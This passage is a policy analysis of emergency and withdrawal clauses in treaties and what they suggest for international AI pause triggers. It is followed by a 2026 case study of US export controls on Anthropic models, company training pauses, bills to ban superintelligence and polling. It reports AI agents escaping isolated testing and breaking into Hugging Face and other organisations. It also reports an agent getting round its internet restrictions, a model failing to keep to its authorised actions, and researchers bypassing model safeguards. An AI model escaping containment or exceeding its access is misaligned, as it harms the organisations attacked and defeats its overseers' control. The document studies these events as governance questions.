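Hafner-Burton and colleagues offer a less flattering explanation, which is that a government that voters can't remove and judges can't overrule has little reason to formally suspend a right it can simply violate. They found that the odds of a derogation were about 2.5 times as high in a stable democracy as elsewhere, with other factors held constant, and about twice as high where courts could rule on the government's actions.

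The two together matter more than you would expect from these figures. The table uses their estimates to compare the odds of a derogation with the odds in a stable democracy that has such courts.

| | Courts can rule on the government's actions | Courts can't |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | 1 | 0.14 |
| Other countries | 0.45 | 0.27 |

Among countries without strong courts, stable democracies were not clearly more likely to derogate than others, since the difference between 0.14 and 0.27 isn't statistically reliable. The data show only whether a court had the formal power to overrule the government, and judges may be too afraid to use it.

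### Buying time at home

Hafner-Burton and colleagues argue that a derogation gives a government time. If the government announces that, because of riots, it will restrict public meetings in one province for 12 months, voters and judges are more willing to accept this than an open-ended restriction. The international notice works mainly because voters and judges can use it to check whether the government extends the restriction to other provinces or keeps it beyond 12 months.

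Stable democracies were more likely than other governments to say which rights they had suspended and for how long. Britain derogated after the attacks of 11 September 2001 so that it could detain foreign terrorism suspects without trial. In 2004 the House of Lords, then its highest court, ruled the derogation unlawful because it applied only to foreigners. Parliament replaced detention with milder orders that restricted suspects' movements and could apply to British citizens as well as foreigners.

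Some emergencies lasted far longer than they should have. Israel's derogation had been in force since 1991, and states that had recently derogated were much more likely to do so again, which is consistent with the ratchet argument. But severe political violence was the best predictor of a long derogation, and some governments scaled theirs back gradually. Turkey suspended several rights in ten provinces in 1990, lifted the restrictions in some of those provinces in early 1991, and in 1992 restored all but one of the suspended rights in the rest.

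This is fairly good evidence about which governments use the clause, but only indirect evidence that it relieves pressure. Hafner-Burton and colleagues didn't measure whether voters became calmer after a notice. Democracies with strong courts may also file more notices because their lawyers insist on it. *Pandemic Pass?*, a study of derogations during Covid-19, found that they didn't fit the earlier finding about democracies. Guatemala filed 18 notices under the covenant and Peru 17.

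A derogation also doesn't stop a government from going further than it has announced. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite research by Eric Neumayer in which autocracies increased their violations of most of the covenant's rights during emergencies.

The notice is the useful part for AI. An agreement could require a government that starts a pause to publish which activities it has stopped, on what evidence, and when it expects to let them resume. Companies could then challenge a pause that exceeded its terms, and campaigners could challenge one that ended early. This requirement would restrain a government with independent courts much more than one without them.

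### Leaving altogether

A derogating state stays in the treaty and promises to resume its obligations. A state leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty under Article X makes no such promise and only has to give the other members and the Security Council three months' notice and its reasons.

North Korea gave notice of its withdrawal in March 1993, after the IAEA demanded access to two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste. The notice period gave diplomats time to respond. After talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two nuclear power reactors.

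That deal broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the following day, because it had already served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

No other state has used Article X. As Finke notes, many members don't recognise North Korea's withdrawal, and the United States still considers it in violation of the treaty. This hasn't changed North Korea's behaviour. An AI agreement could at least prevent the trick with the dates by requiring a country that suspends its withdrawal notice to restart the full notice period.

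The episode also shows why a state might threaten to leave without wanting to. North Korea won a valuable deal with its first notice. Iran's repeated exit bills may serve a similar purpose, since the prospect of a parliamentary vote gives its diplomats something to bargain with.

### Who acts, and who bears the result

The four clauses affect different parties, and whom a clause affects seems to matter more for an agreement's survival than how easy the clause is to use.

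| Clause | Who may start it | What happens if other states do nothing | What became of the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran snapback | Any state in the nuclear deal | Sanctions return after 30 days | Collapsed, after years of decline |
| Seabed deadline | A state whose company plans to mine | The Council must consider an application without finished rules | In force, but the United States offers licences outside it |
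| Human rights derogation | A member in a national emergency | The suspension continues | In force |
| Withdrawal under Article X | Any member | The member leaves after three months | In force, without North Korea |

When a government derogates from a human rights treaty, every other member's obligations stay the same, which is why these treaties have survived hundreds of derogation notices. The sanctions snapback, by contrast, took away something another party had been promised, and that party stopped meeting its own commitments.

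An AI agreement could let one government trigger a pause on its own companies or on another country's. If the trigger applied only to its own companies, other members would have little reason to leave, though they might not trust the pause without inspections. If it applied to another country's companies, that country's government would face demands at home to ignore the pause or quit the agreement, and a great power could do both and withstand the consequences. A one-state trigger is therefore much safer for pauses at home. For pauses abroad, the agreement could also require a second government's support or a failed test that outside experts had repeated.

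The risk of selfish use also grows with the number of states that can pull the trigger. Suppose each member has a 5% chance in any year of wanting to use it for selfish reasons, independently of the others. With two members, the chance that at least one wants to is about 10% a year. With 20 members, it is $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$. If two of the 20 had to act together, the risk would fall to about 26%, or less if rivals seldom share the same selfish reason. Allies often do, however, and the three governments that restored sanctions on Iran acted together from the start.

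The snapback's expiry date also made it harder for Britain, France and Germany to wait for a better moment. They had to use their right by October 2025 or lose it, at a time when inspections had just collapsed and Iran had recently been bombed. They might have acted then even without the deadline. An AI agreement with a similar right could let members extend it for a few months while talks continued, without the consent of the country under suspicion.

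## What happens with no agreed trigger? AI in 2026

Frontier AI systems broke into the computers of several organisations in 2026, and governments had no agreed international trigger for a response. Supporters of triggers would expect such a year to bring harsh, improvised restrictions. The US government imposed one in June, its toughest known action against a frontier model, over a disputed weakness that had caused no known harm. After a far more serious attack in July, however, it left the companies to decide what to pause. The harshest demands came from a few members of Congress who didn't have the votes to enact them.

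### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for cyber defence. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either version. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both versions off for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

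The Commerce Department's order was the first known case of the United States using export controls against a particular frontier model, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* (Ghaffary and Eastland) reported that the department issued the order in a private letter and that lawyers questioned whether export controls could be used this way at all.

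The government acted because researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, but it had not published any standard for how serious such a weakness must be to justify action. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details, and that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same software flaws. If Anthropic's account is right, a trigger based on whether a model gave attackers something new would not have stopped Fable 5.

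The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had promised to deter security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) said it was still unclear which changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Other developers therefore couldn't tell from the case what would get their own models stopped or released again.

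The restriction spread to OpenAI without any formal order. At the government's request, the company limited its new GPT-5.6 model to a few approved customers. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that it didn't want this kind of process to become "the long-term default".

Anthropic responded by asking for a law that would let the government block unsafe models through a transparent process based on technical facts. It had held that view before June, but the suspension does seem to have prompted some practical work. Anthropic began drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for rating weaknesses in safeguards. The scale would cover how much a weakness adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Anthropic said governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when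 to act". The scale could later supply the condition for a trigger.

The case fits the argument that governments without agreed rules improvise badly, but the government may have had motives besides safety. Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon, which had moved in March to label it a supply-chain risk. A government in a dispute with a company might use export controls against it even if an agreement offered a fairer procedure.

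### The July attack and the companies' pauses

Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in isolation escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't conclude that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its technical report. A pause trigger tied to incidents could hardly have stopped the right company's work before then.

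Other companies had similar problems. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, and that one of Meta's models had hacked another company. Semafor reported that President Trump raised the possibility of further controls on AI development. No controls on the scale of the June suspension followed that summer.

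With no agreed trigger, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work. On 7 August OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level in its published safety policy. It paused internal Astra work that didn't meet tighter controls, Reuters reported. On 18 August OpenAI said it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning (training through rewards) that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

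OpenAI paused again in September. On 20 September an agent in training got round restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that training run, then said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press instead reported that OpenAI paused because its agents had probed US government websites over the summer.

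Days later, news emerged that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters summarised. Pointer (2026) noted in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that OpenAI had also postponed its plans to sell shares to the public that year.

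| What stopped | Who decided | What prompted it | How long it lasted | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | US Commerce Department | A reported way past safeguards | 18 days, until Anthropic strengthened safeguards and made promises to the government | Improvised |
| Some internal work on Astra, August | OpenAI | Possible "critical" cyber abilities | Until the work met tighter controls | Published company policy |
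| Some training before release, August | OpenAI | The Hugging Face attack | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | Apparently improvised |
| Outside cyber tests and riskier training, August | Anthropic | Break-ins by AI agents | Several weeks | Apparently improvised |
| Training, testing and tool use of top models, September | OpenAI | An agent that evaded its restrictions | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards | Apparently improvised |
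| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | OpenAI | Poor results in internal tests | No new date announced with the decision | Company judgment |

Only one of these measures clearly came from a threshold that a company had published beforehand, and even that one didn't lead to a long stop. OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level for cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing the model, with its most advanced cyber abilities blocked for ordinary users. The company decided itself when it was safe to resume, the conflict of interest that critics of company scaling policies had complained about in 2023.

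### The White House accord

Trump met the heads of leading technology companies at the White House on 29 September. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. No court can enforce it. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that Trump called the accord a "constitution" under which the companies would police themselves.

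In the two weeks before the accord, Amodei called for a slowdown and Trump rejected one. A week before the accord, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would encourage superintelligence and "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The accord let him respond to public concern without restricting any model, so his government seems to have relieved pressure while conceding as little as possible. External auditors might one day supply evidence for a trigger, but press accounts of the accord mention no audit result that would oblige a company to stop.

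### From a building moratorium to a permanent ban

Congress had proposals to slow AI before the July attack. In March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, drafted a bill to stop construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (Sanders, 2026), cited warnings of catastrophe from experts and industry leaders.

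Some of the proposals after July were much milder. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, a Democrat and a Republican introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Another bipartisan proposal, the FRONTIER Act, would require independent audits and let the government step in when a model posed a catastrophic risk, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). That power to step in would in effect give the United States its own discretionary trigger.

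Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, went much further. They announced a bill on 3 September and presented it in full on 23 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban any AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could lose the right to exist. Axios called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban, in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

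The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. This resumption condition depends on how fast officials work, not on whether any model has become safer. A president could prolong the pause by filling the department's posts slowly, or shorten it by approving weak rules within weeks.

Between March and September, the strongest demand in Congress went from a halt to construction to a permanent ban backed by prison terms. The range of demands also widened, since two bipartisan proposals were weaker than the March bill. Nothing suggested that the ban was close to becoming law. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Associated Press, in the Los Angeles Times, 2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that had failed to agree on weaker rules.

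Researchers outside the companies also asked for longer limits that autumn. The October working paper on the hardwired pause envisaged a stop of a decade or more. It called for governments to negotiate the stop and did not anticipate an emergency order.

After the elections of 3 November, the demands continued but didn't become harsher. Later that month, Representative Ansari called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence, as the Sanders bill did. According to VOA, she added that it "can't wait until 2027", when the newly elected Congress would take office.

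### Public opinion before and after the attack

Public support for a pause was already high a year before the Hugging Face attack. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) found that about two-thirds of Americans favoured one. Slightly fewer supported an immediate pause until developers could prove that advanced AI was safe, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025). A Data for Progress poll in September 2026 found similar support for the Sanders and Casar bill, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

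The table lists the Verasight and Data for Progress polls alongside the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll from just before the attack, and two more from September. One of the September polls is by Reuters and Ipsos, reported in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, and the other is Public First's six-country poll for Politico.

| Poll | Dates | Sample | What people were asked | Answers |
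|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 US adults | Do you favour a temporary pause on more powerful AI systems? | 67% in favour, 16% opposed |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | The same voters | A temporary ban, or no rules? | 63% ban, 17% no rules |
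| Data for Progress | Early September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely US voters | Do you support a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Public First | 13–15 September 2026 | More than 2,000 people in each country | Is AI advanced enough that further development should pause, or should work on stronger models continue? | 45–51% pause, 31–40% continue |
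| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | 1,277 US adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |

Most of the gap between 21% support for a ban in June and 68% in September probably comes from the questions, so these two rows of the table are weak evidence that support tripled over the summer. In June people could choose mandatory standards instead of a ban, while in September they could only support or oppose the bill. When the only alternative in the June poll was no rules, 63% chose a temporary ban. Changing the alternative moved support by about 40 points within a single survey, far more than any difference between polls that asked similar questions before and after July.

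Other polls suggest that concern was steady. In May, 71% of Americans said AI was moving too fast in an Economist/YouGov poll (Tech Newsday, *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds*, 2026). In late September, the figure was 64% in an AP-NORC poll (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Different pollsters use different samples, so this doesn't prove that concern fell, but it gives no sign of a surge.

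The Reuters/Ipsos poll is more useful because it repeated a question. The share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, its highest level since the question began in March. If the August sample was about the same size, the margin of error on that change is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.375 \times 0.625}{1277}} \approx 3.8 \text{ points},$$

so chance alone could account for it. Both readings also came after the attack, so the change between them can't measure the attack's effect.

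The public wasn't clearly asking for anything harsher in September than it had before July. In June, 82% had already agreed that companies shouldn't build smarter-than-human AI until they could show they could control it. The difference by September was that prominent politicians had begun to ask for something similar. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in a mid-September survey of 2,051 adults that few wanted to end AI development altogether, while most wanted to slow it down.

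### A small test of the relief argument

The AI Policy Institute's June poll comes close to the survey experiment that could show whether a limited measure satisfies people. The institute asked voters about banning a new data centre in their area, and kept the wording of the ban the same while changing the alternative. When the alternative was a data centre with no AI-specific rules, 57% supported the ban. Offering mandatory safeguards, a more limited measure, cut support for the ban by a third, to 38%.

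This is encouraging for people who think triggers relieve pressure, but a third is not a lot. In the earlier worked example, where a government loses 80 by breaking the agreement, a pause that removed a third of the pressure would prevent every break only if the government lost no more than about 13 by using it. The comparison is loose, because support in a poll isn't the same as pressure on a government, and permanent safeguards may reassure people more than a 60-day pause would. The poll also took place a month before the Hugging Face attack.

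### Whether the companies' pauses calmed anyone

The clearest reaction to the August pauses came from the sponsors of the ban. On 3 September, 16 days after OpenAI announced its training pause, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* quoted past promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop if they couldn't keep their systems safe, and said none of them had taken "meaningful steps to back up these words". The sponsors had some reason for this criticism, since OpenAI had already restarted its largest run and released Astra that day.

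The companies' promises seem to have given their critics a standard to hold them to. Christiano predicted in 2023 that published policies would do this, and he thought it would be useful. Critics of triggers also expect this when they argue that a public threshold gives campaigners a common target. But the sponsors used the promises to argue for a permanent ban, while the companies had promised only temporary halts.

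The pauses had no visible effect on the wider public. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown, yet 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The August pauses may have reassured some people or alarmed others, but no poll appears to have asked about the pauses directly. The AP-NORC poll ran from 24 to 28 September. OpenAI announced its second pause around the time the interviews started, and the White House accord came the day after they ended.

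These pauses were also not a fair test of an international trigger, because people had no reason to expect them, most had no published end date, and foreign competitors could carry on.

### Other reasons for the pressure

The midterm elections are the most obvious rival explanation for the bills. Data centres were an issue in several major races, and possible presidential candidates for 2028 were publishing plans for AI. Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, announced one the day before Sanders and Casar presented their bill in full. The two wanted the bill to be a top priority if Democrats won back Congress, which suggests that they wrote it partly for the campaign. Ansari's demand came after the election, so campaigning can't explain everything, but one member's post is weak evidence.

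Resignations probably mattered less to the bill than their publicity suggests. Sanders and Casar announced it five days before Jacob Coxon left Anthropic on 8 September, warning that superhuman AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Data for Progress published its poll the day after Coxon resigned, so it had probably done most of its interviews before people heard of him. His warning, and those of colleagues who backed him, could still have influenced the polls later that month.

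AI companies' own warnings may also have alarmed people. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* raised the possibility that the companies had commercial motives, since Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for customers before planned share sales. Voters who suspected such motives would have given the warnings less weight.

Much of the worry was also older than the incidents or had little to do with them. The share of Americans who thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI had already risen from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). The share very concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from 41% to 53% in about a year. In October, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. A trigger based on safety tests wouldn't help someone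 afraid of losing a job. However, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems, the kind of harm such a trigger could address.

### One year and no control group

In the four weeks from 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra critical and released it, Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Coxon resigned, Amodei called for a slowdown, and OpenAI paused its training again. Polls taken a month apart can't separate the effects of these events.

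Existing data might isolate the effect of the July attack better. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Comparing people who answered before Hugging Face disclosed the attack with people who answered afterwards could detect a change of roughly three points in support for strict regulation, if each group had about 2,500 people. The two groups might differ in other ways, but much less would have happened between their responses than between June and September.

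Public First's poll allows a very rough comparison between places with and without a trigger. The EU's alert and recall procedure covers France, Germany and Spain, while Britain, Canada and the United States have nothing equivalent. A Commission spokesman had raised the possibility of a recall only two days before the interviews began. Yet support for a pause was between 45.1% and 50.8% in all six countries, so the procedure can't have changed support by more than about six points unless other national differences hid the effect. However, probably few Europeans had heard of the procedure, and the Commission had never used its power to recall a model.

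An international trigger would probably have made the biggest difference in July. A condition based on AI agents attacking outside organisations would clearly have applied to OpenAI, and an automatic trigger could have stopped the training of similar models by late July instead of mid-August. It is much less certain that this would have prevented the Sanders bill. For months before the attack, Sanders had wanted to stop new data centres, and in his September release he demanded that humanity never build a system it couldn't fully control. A 60-day pause would have met neither demand, but it might have given the sponsors of the milder bipartisan bills a working example to cite.
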